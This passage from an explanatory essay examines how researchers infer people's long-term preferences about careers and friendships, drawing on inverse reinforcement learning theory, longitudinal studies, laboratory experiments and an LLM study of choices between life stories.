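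Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away has its value divided by 1 + kd, where k measures how steeply the person discounts. Let k be 1 and let R be 2.4, more than twice the cost of the work, and ignore the tiny penalty for delay. If the reward comes the day after the work, her options look like this each morning:

Work today: −1 + 2.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2

Work tomorrow: −1 ÷ 2 + 2.4 ÷ 3 = 0.3

Each day she prefers to work tomorrow, until the last day, when she works because 0.2 is better than nothing. Maya might put off ringing an old friend for eight weeks in the same way, and an algorithm whose model leaves out procrastination would conclude by the sixth week that she had stopped caring about the friendship. Because a friendship has no deadline, she may never make the call that would correct the mistake.

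In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a fuller model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and style of discounting together. It distinguishes naive people, who don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, from sophisticated people, who do. In their example, a naive walker sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the shop. When someone chose doughnuts on two trips out of three, the algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

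A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, which seems right given only three trips. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain similar walks, the highest-rated explanations were about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The algorithm could produce the same explanations only because the researchers had included temptation in the model.

### When the discount factor is slightly wrong

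The table for the 99 dull days shows how much can depend on the discount factor, and estimates of how people discount vary widely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out what happens when an algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5, which means that their rankings are largely unrelated.

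Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's own, the learnt reward function is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The result holds for all the standard behavioural models, in any setting where a person's actions affect what happens next.

Their explanation uses three states, which can stand for stages of a career. Maya can go straight into a job, or she can train first and take the job a year later. Take any reward function for her, add 90 points for starting the training, and subtract 100 points for moving on to the job. An algorithm that assumes a yearly discount factor of 0.9 will predict the same behaviour as before, because the two changes cancel:

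90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0

It therefore has no way to tell which of the two reward functions is hers. If Maya's own discount factor is 0.95, however, the changes don't cancel:

90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5

The altered reward function makes training 5 points worse for Maya, which could reverse her ranking. A better guess at the discount factor doesn't remove the problem. If the algorithm assumed 0.949, adding 94,900 points and subtracting 100,000 would leave its predictions unchanged but make training 100 points worse for her.

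Nobody's life contains rewards of that size, which is the best reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast. It describes the worst case, so a single pair of badly behaved reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidates to plausible reward functions might help, provided the true one is still among them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment from 2024, cites experiments in which a wrong behavioural model caused large errors in the inferred reward, but a less wrong one caused smaller errors.

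For long-term processes, though, some of the troublesome pairs are plausible. They differ in whether the reward comes early or late, which for an apprentice is the difference between enjoying the training and putting up with it for the sake of what follows. Researchers most want to know which of these is true. Ruling one out in advance would make the algorithm more reliable only by assuming the answer it was meant to infer.

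Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for mistakes about the outcomes of actions, such as the chance that an apprentice ends up with a workshop of her own. But in the Boltzmann-rational model, a mistake about how reliably a person picks the better option does not cause this problem. Skalse and Abate left hyperbolic discounting as an open question, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examined a few months later.

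### What choices alone cannot identify

Economists met the same problem earlier, when they began to model decisions about schooling, jobs, retirement and children. In these models, a person compares her options each period by adding up, for each one, its value to her now, the discounted value of what it leads to, and a random shock that the researcher doesn't see. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, asked how much of such a model a researcher could recover from unlimited data on what people chose and what happened next.

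"Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes" (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that a researcher can work out what the options are worth to people only after fixing the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks, and the present and future value of one reference option. People's recorded choices don't reveal any of these, because some set of preferences will fit the data exactly whatever values the researcher picks.

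In particular, a model of people who care about the future always has a twin in which they don't. Suppose that, compared with staying at home, a year in the workshop is unpleasant for Maya but gives her prospects worth 5 points next year:

Patient and not enjoying it: −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5

Enjoying it and indifferent to the future: 2.5 + 0 × 5 = 2.5

Both versions of Maya choose the workshop equally often. The wrong explanation fitted 99 days out of 100 in the dull-days example, but here it fits every choice, so more data of the same kind would not help.

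According to Magnac and Thesmar, an exclusion restriction can identify the discount factor, but knowing the date on which the decisions end does not. An exclusion restriction is the assumption that something changes an option's later consequences without changing its immediate value. Suppose two groups are offered apprenticeships with the same work and pay, but only one group's certificate would allow them to open their own workshops. If that group is more likely to sign up, its members must be giving weight to the future, and the size of the difference helps researchers estimate how much.

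Abbring and Daljord (2020) later showed that even under restrictions of this kind on what options are worth now, more than one discount factor may fit the same choices. But the restriction has testable consequences, so the data can sometimes show that it is false.

Exclusion restrictions are easier to find for careers than for friendships. Governments often change pensions and licensing rules, which can alter what a career will be worth in ten years without altering what it is like today. It is hard to think of anything that would do the same for a friendship.

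Magnac and Thesmar also assume that people have correct expectations about the results of their choices, which they call "quite a strong assumption". If it is wrong, a researcher may mistake an apprentice's over-optimism about her prospects for a love of the work.

### People who are still learning

Most IRL methods also assume that the person has a settled way of acting, but someone learning a craft tries things, finds out what works and changes what she does. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated such learners and found that an algorithm can sometimes infer more about preferences from a learner than from an expert.

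The simplest example has two buttons, one of which usually gives an apple and the other a banana. If the buttons are so unreliable that each gives either fruit half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer one button, so we can't infer her taste in fruit from her choices. But if she is still learning what the buttons do and gets an apple, we can tell whether she liked it by whether she presses the same button again or switches.

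Giles and Chan then built a case with four reward functions that would all produce the same behaviour in a settled person. They did this by moving rewards between earlier and later steps, the method behind Skalse and Abate's result. After 500 attempts by a fairly consistent learner, the algorithm had identified the right reward function with near certainty, but it learned nothing from a settled person. An apprentice's early years are therefore more useful than they look. A beginner who drops a method after one try has shown what she thought of the outcome. It is harder to tell whether a master who always cuts a scroll the same way likes the result or is just used to it.

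The algorithm has to model the person as someone who is still learning. In another simulation, a learner moved around a five-by-five grid towards two rewards of unknown size. There were 25 possible combinations of rewards, so a blind guess had a 4% chance of being right. After 181 attempts, an algorithm that wrongly assumed that the learner had finished learning gave the true combination a probability barely above 4%. Its inferences were worst for the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of giving people trial runs before collecting data. Errors about the details of the learning process mattered much less. For one type of learner, the algorithm still gave the true combination a probability of at least 20% across most of the settings Giles and Chan tried.

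On the grid, learners revealed more than settled people when everyone's choices were noisy, but less when everyone chose consistently. All the learners were computer programs that followed known rules and received their reward at the end of every attempt. This setup is fairly similar to learning to carve, since an apprentice may cut dozens of scrolls in a year and can see how each one came out. Most people get only a few attempts at choosing a career, so the setup is a poor model of that choice.

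### Following the same people for years

*The Career Decisions of Young Men* (Keane and Wolpin, 1997) uses one of the best-known panels, the American National Longitudinal Surveys, which had followed a group of young men since 1979. It draws on 11 years of data on each man's schooling, work, occupation and wages. In its model, a man chooses every year between school, a white-collar job, a blue-collar job, the military and staying at home. Each option has its own value and also changes what he can earn later, because schooling and experience build skills. Keane and Wolpin estimated the values that made the model best match what the men had done.

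A basic version of the model fitted poorly, but an extended version matched the data on schooling, jobs and wages very well and made reasonable forecasts of later careers. The extended model also implied that differences present at sixteen explained about 90% of the variation in how well the men could expect their lives to go.

Because the panel follows the same men over time, the model can connect a man's dull year in a classroom at eighteen with his office job at twenty-five, which would be impossible with snapshots of different men. But the model needs strong assumptions to fit the data. Magnac and Thesmar list it among the studies that choose a particular mathematical form for people's preferences, and that choice can determine results that the data alone do not. With a different form, the model might attribute more or less of an office job's appeal to liking the work rather than wanting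 the prospects. The model also sorts the men into a few types with fixed talents and tastes, and assumes that each man knows his own type from the start. This rules out a man taking an office job and discovering that he hates it, so the 90% cannot be evidence that people rarely make such discoveries.

The economist Todd Stinebrickner and Ralph Stinebrickner studied those discoveries directly. Their Berea Panel Study followed students who entered Berea College in Kentucky in 2000 and 2001, and surveyed them roughly 12 times a year. The students reported what grades they expected, how much they enjoyed college and what they thought they would earn with and without a degree. The researchers could compare these answers with the students' actual grades and see who left.

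In *Academic Performance and College Dropout* (2014), the Stinebrickners used the answers to estimate a model in which students revise their expectations as their grades come in. They attributed 45% of the dropout in the first two years to what students learned about their academic performance. Poor grades made college less enjoyable for these students and lowered what they expected to earn afterwards, so staying no longer seemed worth it. Few of them had failed out or left because they feared they would. *A Major in Science?* (2014), which used the same panel, found that many students arrived expecting to take a science degree but relatively few finished one, mainly because they had overestimated how well they would do in science.

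These students had the kind of experience that Maya lacks in her two-hour session, and it changed their minds within a year or two. Without the surveys, a researcher would have seen only that a student enrolled in physics and left, and could have explained it by a change in taste, impatience or bad luck. The students' answers about expected grades and enjoyment considerably narrow the possible explanations.

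The study still depends on students reporting their expectations accurately, and on a model of how they combine grades, enjoyment and earnings into a decision. It also covers a single small college that charges no tuition and mostly admits students from poorer families, so money may matter more or less in decisions to leave other colleges. The study explains why students left but doesn't show whether leaving made them better off. Showing that would require asking them years later how satisfied they were, as some long-running surveys do, and comparing them with similar students who stayed in college because of something close to chance.

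## What laboratory experiments lasting minutes or days can show

Unlike the Stinebrickners, who couldn't choose which students left college, a laboratory experimenter can assign experiences at random. A later difference between the groups is then probably due to the experience rather than to the kind of person who seeks it out. But few people would let chance decide how they spend the next six years, so laboratory researchers study one part of a friendship or a craft at a time, such as a frank conversation or an hour of practice.

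### Closeness in forty-five minutes

Aron, Melinat and colleagues, in *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), tried to make strangers feel close during a single psychology class. They paired up the students and gave each pair three sets of questions, with fifteen minutes for each set. Both students answered every question. An early question was whom they would most like as a dinner guest, and a late one was when they had last cried in front of someone. Other pairs, chosen at random, got small-talk questions, including one about the advantages and disadvantages of artificial Christmas trees.

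Afterwards the 50 pairs rated their closeness on a seven-point scale. Pairs given the personal questions averaged 4.06 and pairs who made small talk averaged 3.25, a large difference by the standards of psychology. In two further experiments, matching partners on important attitudes made no detectable difference to closeness, and neither did telling them they would like each other. Telling them that the aim was to get close also made no detectable difference on average, which makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

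On one of the measures, students rated their new partners higher than 30% of similar students had rated the closest relationship in their lives. Aron and colleagues acknowledge that people may use the scale differently for someone they have just met. That seems much more likely than the students having become that close, which would contradict Hall's estimate that a good friendship takes more than 200 hours.

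Seven weeks after the third experiment, Aron and colleagues asked what had become of the pairs. Of the 58 pairs they heard about, 57% had talked again, 35% had done something together and 37% had sat together in class. There was no comparison group, and classmates often talk anyway. The researchers wanted to produce only a temporary feeling, and they doubt that the procedure creates loyalty or commitment.

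Later studies have similar gaps. Missouri State University (2021) describes a version for schoolchildren, who considered their partner more of a friend than they did a classmate they hadn't been paired with. That comparison can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of spending time together. *Inefficient Social Disconnection* followed people in a team competition. On teams put together by existing friends, taking part made teammates who weren't yet friends 20 percentage points more likely to be friends four months later. Pairs matched by the organisers formed no lasting relationships.

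A researcher could have Maya spend 45 minutes with one of the workshop's apprentices and find out whether she likes him. Whether he would help her move flat a year later may depend more on who else they both know than on how much she liked him at first.

### Learning a skill and wanting to have it

In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could consult a chatbot capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The quiz covered ideas they had used only minutes earlier, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work.

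The group with the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% gap, though it works out at about 15%. The chatbot did not make people significantly faster on average. The four people who had it write all their code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But these people chose how to use the chatbot, so the seven may have been better or keener programmers to begin with.

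*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial with nearly a thousand high school pupils. In four 90-minute sessions, pupils practised mathematics problems and then sat an exam without help. Some practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or a tutoring version that was given the solutions and instructed to offer hints instead of answers.

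| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no chatbot | Exam score, compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

Pupils without a chatbot averaged 32 out of 100 in the exam, so the 17% drop was about 5 points. The ordinary chatbot got the practice problems right only about half the time, but *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, found that its mistakes were probably not the main cause of the drop. Pupils were asking for answers instead of working them out, and a more accurate chatbot would make that more tempting.

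The earlier version also reports that pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Those who had used the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam, although they hadn't. Asking pupils how well they had learned would therefore have given the wrong answer even after 90 minutes.

Neither trial measured how much anyone wanted the skill. Shen and Tamkin paid every programmer a flat $150, told them to finish as fast as they could and gave them no reason to need Trio again. The four who left all the coding to the chatbot may not have cared about learning Trio, or they may have been following the instruction to work fast.

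The best hints about preferences come from what people did in the pilot studies and what they wrote after the main one. In one pilot, 35% of the programmers who had been told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in another pilot with stricter warnings. They apparently wanted to finish more than they wanted the practice, at least in a paid online task. In the main study, some participants who had the chatbot wrote within the hour that they had been "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention to how the library worked. Only a quarter of all participants left comments, so nobody knows how common this regret was.

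To measure how much people want a skill, a researcher would have to make them give something up for it. Maya could choose between taking home a machine-cut scroll and spending the afternoon carving a worse one herself. If she chose to carve, she might want the skill or just enjoy carving. The researcher could then ask whether she would still choose to carve that afternoon if she knew she could never carve again. If she would, becoming skilled can't be her only reason.

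### Tastes nobody gets round to discovering

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves what to try. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) work out which tastes a sensible person would never discover. They imagine a consumer, Alice, who learns exactly how much she likes something once she has tried enough of it, and never forgets. To try something new, she must give up whatever she would otherwise have enjoyed, so she samples an unpromising option only if she could gain enough from it over the rest of her life. She is less likely to do so if she is impatient, poor or short of time, or if the smallest informative sample, which they call a "nibble", is large.

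As Alice gets older, more of her remaining mistakes are underestimates, because she tries the things she overrates and finds out, but may never try the things she underrates. Her choices eventually settle even if she hasn't found what she would like best. A person who chooses the same thing year after year may therefore have stopped exploring, which weakens the common inference from records of behaviour that she knows her own tastes.

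To test the theory, Delaney and colleagues had 646 people buy invented fruits in an online game that converted their points into money. Each fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points to a given player, and "bread", which was always available, was worth 65. Players saw only a rough guess of each fruit's value until they bought it. Among those who played ten rounds, 16% tried every fruit, compared with 50% of those who played twenty. In both groups, about a third of players ended the game with no reason to try another fruit, because none of the untried ones looked better than bread, even though at least one was. Players still earned most of the possible points, averaging 85% over ten rounds and 90% over twenty.

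A computer told the players each fruit's value instead of having them taste it, so the game tested whether people explore, not how well they read their own reactions. In 21% of choices, players picked a fruit they knew was worse than another available one, even though the values were on the screen.

One unit was always enough to learn a fruit's value, so the game did not test cases that need a large sample. This matters most for Maya. If apprentices spend two years sharpening tools before anyone lets them carve, she would need about 3,800 hours to sample the apprenticeship. A summer course would take far less time, but she would be sampling something slightly different.

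### What people see in a short clip

Suppose the researcher shows Maya two short films, one of an apprentice's day at the bench and one of the same apprentice's day off. Her choice between them may depend only on what happens in the films, or also on what she thinks each day would lead to.

Most methods of learning rewards from such comparisons assume that people add up the rewards inside each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* calls this sum the "partial return" and proposes an alternative, regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. When there is no luck involved, regret is:

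Best achievable value at the start − (reward during the clip + best achievable value at the end)

In the paper's example, two cars are near a brick wall. One is undamaged when its clip ends but is about to crash, and the other scrapes the wall while escaping. The first clip has the higher partial return, but the second has the lower regret.

For Maya, let the apprentice's prospects be worth 44 points at the start of either day. The day at the bench costs 1 point and leaves prospects worth 45. The day off is worth 2 points, but the apprentice misses a lesson and is left with prospects worth 40:

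Regret of the day at the bench: 44 − (−1 + 45) = 0

Regret of the day off: 44 − (2 + 40) = 2

Maya prefers the day off by 3 points if she judges by partial return, but prefers the day at the bench by 2 points if she judges by regret. She would pick the bench 5% of the time under partial return and 88% of the time under regret, according to the usual formula for turning such differences into choices.

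In the delivery game described earlier, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Reward functions learned by assuming that people choose based on regret also led to behaviour that served people's preferences better. So people look beyond the end of a clip, and a comparison that takes seconds can contain information about their long-term preferences.

It also reflects their beliefs about what will happen next. Unlike the players in the delivery game, Maya has to guess how much a missed lesson will set her back. The paper acknowledges that people are worse at recognising good decisions in fields they don't know well.

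### Peaks, endings and duration

The researcher could instead arrange a trial week at the workshop and ask Maya afterwards how it was. Her answer would depend on how she remembers the week. In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues studied how people remember episodes.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students did the same for 60 seconds and then kept the hand in for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, which involved more pain in total but ended less painfully.

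Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found the same pattern in patients who reported their pain minute by minute during a colonoscopy. Patients' later ratings roughly followed the average of their pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes. The length of the procedure, which ranged from a few minutes to over an hour, made almost no difference to the ratings. Psychologists call these findings the peak-end rule and duration neglect.

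If Maya's memory worked this way, the last afternoon could determine how she judged the whole week. Suppose she scored the five days 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, because on Friday a cellist came in and played an instrument Maya had helped to mend. The daily average is 5, but the average of the peak and the end is 9. A week of steady 7s would have been better on four of the five days, but she would remember it as worse. Asking her every evening would avoid this problem, but her decision about whether to go back would probably still depend on her memory.

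Applying these findings to whole careers is risky. Ninety seconds in cold water have no meaning beyond how they feel, so it is fairly easy to call the students' choice a mistake. If Maya gives extra weight to how her apprenticeship ended, she may be making the same mistake, or she may be judging, as Velleman would allow, that success gave the early years meaning. She is also unlikely to overlook how long the apprenticeship lasted, since it took up most of her twenties.

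### Answers that change within days

A single session can't show whether people would give the same answer a week later. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many years of life they would gain and how many children depended on them. People judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

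Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, 6% to 20% of answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the pair. People were least consistent when the choice involved many trade-offs, as Maya's does. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart.

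These figures give a rough idea of how much inconsistency to expect when nothing important has changed. If a person departs from her usual answer at random with probability *e*, two of her answers to the same question will differ with this probability:

2 × *e* × (1 − *e*)

With *e* at 6% this is 11%, and with *e* at 20% it is 32%. So if a researcher gave Maya the same forty comparisons at twenty-six and at thirty-two, and a quarter of her answers changed, that alone would be weak evidence that her preferences had changed. Asking her each question twice in the first week would show how often her answers change anyway.

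Keswani and colleagues doubt that the instability was all noise. Some people relied on fewer of the patients' details as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers better evidence. The choices fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. Two weeks is less than 1% of a six-year apprenticeship, and even month-long chatbot trials cover little more than 1%.

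### From ingredients to years

Even if these experiments gave an accurate score for each part of Maya's apprenticeship, a researcher would still have to assume how the scores combine to estimate the value of all six years. The simplest assumption is that they add up, so that an hour of carving is worth the same to her in any year, whatever else is going on in her life. Delaney and colleagues make the same assumption about Alice for convenience, and it was true in their fruit game because they wrote the rules.

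Let Maya score a day of sharpening at 3, a day of carving at 7 and a day in her present job at 5. An evening with a new acquaintance gets 6 and an evening with an old friend gets 8. The apprenticeship consists of two years of sharpening and four of carving, and the total for each path is its average working day plus its average evening:

Going: (2 × 3 + 4 × 7) ÷ 6 + 6 = 11.7

Staying: 5 + 8 = 13

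Staying wins. But these are the scores of a beginner among strangers. If carving gets better by a point a year as her skill grows, and the acquaintances become as good as old friends after the first year, the ranking reverses. It reverses again if losing touch with her old friends costs her 2 points throughout:

| How the ingredients combine | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stay as measured | 11.7 | 13 |
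| Carving and new friendships improve | 14.3 | 13 |
| They improve, but losing touch costs 2 points | 12.3 | 13 |

All three rows are consistent with the same laboratory scores. They differ in things the experiments didn't measure, so more precise scores wouldn't help to choose between them.

A researcher can check part of the assumption in four afternoons. Maya could spend one carving alone, one carving while a friend visits, one resting alone and one resting with the friend. If the values simply add up, the friend's company should add as much to carving as to resting. Suppose she scores carving at 9 with the friend and 5 alone, and resting at 8 with the friend and 7 alone. Company then adds 4 points to carving but only 1 to resting, so the values don't simply add up.

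If company turned out to be worth the same in both places, the researcher would know only that the values add up over a weekend. By her fourth winter in the new city, Maya might miss her friends far more, or hardly at all. A weekend also can't show how much better carving gets between the first year and the fourth. To learn that, the researcher has to study people who have carved for four years or ask Maya to imagine it.

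## Hypothetical choices between whole lives and careers

A researcher who wants Maya to imagine four years of carving can give her a written description of them. Suppose Maya reads two life stories, each about a page long. One follows an instrument maker from her apprenticeship to her death, and the other follows a woman who stays in her home town and keeps the friends she made at school. The researcher then asks Maya which life she would prefer for herself.

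A story presents the craft, the friends, the money and the ending together, so Maya can judge how they combine, and the researcher doesn't have to assume that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its parts. Maya also doesn't have to weigh the chance that the workshop goes badly, because she reads how it went. And the researcher can randomly assign readers to versions that differ in one detail. If half read that the maker dies at 78 and the other half read that she dies at 84, any difference in how often they choose her life must come from those six years or from chance.

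### Twenty-eight lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave such choices to a broadly representative sample of Americans. They gave the same choices to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots.

The researchers started from 28 template stories of three to five paragraphs, half about women and half about men. They also published a sample story in the same form, which they did not use in the study. It is about a folk singer from Knoxville who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis four days after the diagnosis. Each time a story appeared, a computer drew an age at death between 60 and 90 and set the household income between two-thirds and four-thirds of a typical figure for the occupation. Some stories also gained a sentence about good health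 or hardship at work. In the sample story, the hardship includes the singer's arguments with her brothers over the band's direction.

People read six pairs of stories. Those who came back four weeks later read another six, one of which they had already seen. Abdel Haq and colleagues dropped anyone who had spent less than 30 seconds on a pair, which left 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They weighted these people to match the adult population. Participants typically took about two minutes over each pair. The researchers also told GPT-5.4 to answer as an adult American. In one version it had to answer immediately with a single letter, and in another it could reason first.

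Two people who read the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time. Because each story was about equally likely to be chosen, the correlation between their choices is the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed:

0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22

GPT-5.4's choice correlated with a person's at 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first, which means that they agreed about two times in three. So GPT-5.4's choice is a better guide to which life a stranger would choose than another stranger's choice is.

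### Noise and real disagreement

Two strangers may disagree because they want different lives, or because one of them wasn't concentrating. The repeated pair helps to tell these apart. People made the same choice as four weeks earlier 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that each person has a settled preference between the two lives, and on each occasion either follows it or answers at random. Only people who follow their preference both times add to the correlation, so if *n* is the share of random answers:

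(1 − *n*)² = 0.49, which gives *n* = 0.30

People therefore behaved as if they answered at random 30% of the time. If everyone wanted the same lives, two strangers would agree as often as one person agrees with herself. They agreed much less, and from the gap between 0.22 and 0.49 Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, in an average pair, 80% of people really prefer one life and 20% prefer the other. The split in the answers is closer to even, because half of the random ones go to each life:

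0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

GPT-5.4 had advantages over a stranger as a predictor because it answered more consistently and usually sided with the majority, whereas a stranger has a one in five chance of preferring the less popular life. Allowing for both advantages, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out 100%.

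Predicting one person's choice is harder. On the same assumptions, a researcher who knew only what the majority preferred could predict 71% of people's answers. GPT-5.4 predicted 68%, close to the limit for any method that makes the same prediction for everyone. A researcher who knew each person's own settled preference could predict 85%. A careers adviser would need to know Maya's own settled preference to help her, because she may well belong to the 20%.

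The calculation treats every change of mind within four weeks as random. Keswani and colleagues doubted that this was true of the kidney choices they studied, and it may not be true here either. Someone who reads about a close family and then spends a month thinking about her own brothers might choose differently for a good reason.

### What a longer life is worth

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life by dividing the effect of longevity on their choices by the effect of income. Random answers weaken both effects by the same proportion, so they don't change the ratio.

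When it answered at once, GPT-5.4 responded 1.27 times as strongly as people did to income, and 1.84 times as strongly to longevity:

1.84 ÷ 1.27 = 1.45

It therefore valued longevity about 45% more highly than people did, or 44% before rounding.

| | People | GPT-5.4, answering at once | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
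| Correlation with own choice on a repeated pair | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Estimated share of random answers | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| Value of longevity, compared with people's | – | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Value of avoiding hardship at work, compared with people's | – | 32% lower | 75% higher |

Abdel Haq and colleagues call the valuations from immediate answers similar to people's because the margin of error includes no difference, but it also includes a value of longevity nearly twice people's. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it predicted choices better but matched this trade-off less closely. Across the eight versions of OpenAI's models they tried, the value of longevity ranged from 72% below people's to 126% above. A researcher with no human answers to check against wouldn't know which version to trust.

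These figures are all relative to people's own valuations, which are part of a companion study. Chandra and Schwartzstein (2025), in *Living Large or Long*, registered that study's design in March 2025. Economists usually estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, which assumes that workers can judge very small risks of death. Life stories avoid that assumption, and the plan included several tests of whether the choices reflect underlying preferences. In April 2026 the companion study was still an unpublished manuscript. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, surveyed 20,000 people in seven countries about a related trade-off and found that a typical person would accept no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life.

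The life stories are less informative about Maya's decision, which is mainly about work and friends, because each template combines relationships, career, hobbies and cause of death. GPT-5.4's valuations of these combinations followed people's closely, especially when it answered immediately. But 28 templates are too few to show which part of a life readers liked. Readers who chose a life like the folk singer's might have liked the music, the closeness to her brothers or the freedom to travel. To measure the value of friendship, a researcher would have to add and remove friends in otherwise identical stories, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did with hardship at work.

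A researcher could also ask about each part of life separately. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected over a million choices about 126 aspects of well-being from 3,358 people. They estimated how much people valued a one-point increase in each aspect on a 100-point scale. To value a whole life this way, a researcher would again have to assume how the aspects combine.

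### Adding personal details

GPT-5.4 might have predicted better with information about the person choosing, so Abdel Haq and colleagues ran the test two more times. In the second run, they gave the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In the third, they added the person's answers to eight questions about topics such as risk, hardship, money and the importance of a long life.

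| What GPT-5.4 had about the person | Correlation when answering at once | Correlation when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond being an adult American | 0.326 | 0.356 |
| Age, gender, marital status and children | 0.330 | 0.360 |
| The same, plus eight attitudes | 0.356 | 0.331 |

The details made almost no difference to how closely GPT-5.4's choices matched the person's. The attitudes improved the match slightly when it answered at once and worsened it slightly when it reasoned first. The information did affect its choices, which changed far more than when it simply answered the same question again. People gave fairly similar answers to the eight attitude questions four weeks later, so the attitudes were not meaningless.

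Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that an LLM may never have learned how personal characteristics relate to preferences, because much of its training text gives little information about the writer. If so, telling it that Maya is twenty-six, single and fond of wood might change its answer without improving it. In the study, the best predictor of a person's choice was their own earlier choice between the same two lives.

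### When a longer life looks worse

Readers may ignore the length of a life even when a story states it. The psychologists Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi showed this in 2001 with short biographies of an invented woman, Jen, who was extremely happy until she died suddenly and painlessly. Some people read that she died at 30 and others at 60, yet the two groups rated her life about equally desirable.

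In another version, Jen lived five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than the rest. Readers rated this life lower than the shorter one. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. They also found that readers rated a miserable life higher when it continued for five more years that were slightly less bad. As in the peak-end findings, ratings depended heavily on the ending and very little on the duration.

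Velleman would accept that a late success can give earlier struggles a new meaning, but it is hard to see how five pleasant years could make a happy life worse, so the judgment that they do looks like a mistake.

Readers in Abdel Haq and colleagues' study were clearly more likely to choose a life when it was longer, so they did not neglect length in the same way. They could compare both ages at death side by side, while people who read that Jen died at 30 did not see a version in which she died at 60. The added years also came without any description. A story like the folk singer's would include the same concerts and boots whether the woman died at 78 or 84, so the extra years wouldn't make her life seem less happy on average.

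A story about an apprenticeship would usually describe its later years. Maya may prefer the instrument maker's story if it ends on the day a famous cellist buys the maker's best cello, rather than after ten more contented years of repairing school violins. Researchers could measure how much the ending affects readers' choices by giving the two versions to different readers.

### Imagined jobs and the jobs people later held

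Hypothetical choices would be more convincing if they predicted what people later did. Wiswall and Zafar (2016), in *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, tested this with students at New York University. In 2012, 247 students considered 16 sets of three job offers, imagining each time that they were thirty and had to choose one. The jobs differed in features such as pay, hours, the risk of being fired and whether part-time work was possible, and the researchers told students that the jobs were otherwise identical.

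That last instruction deals with a problem in records of real careers, which don't show why someone holds a job. A woman in a flexible, badly paid job may value the flexibility, or she may like her colleagues, or no employer may have offered her anything else. The imagined choices rule out the last two explanations, because she can have any of the jobs described and none comes with particular colleagues.

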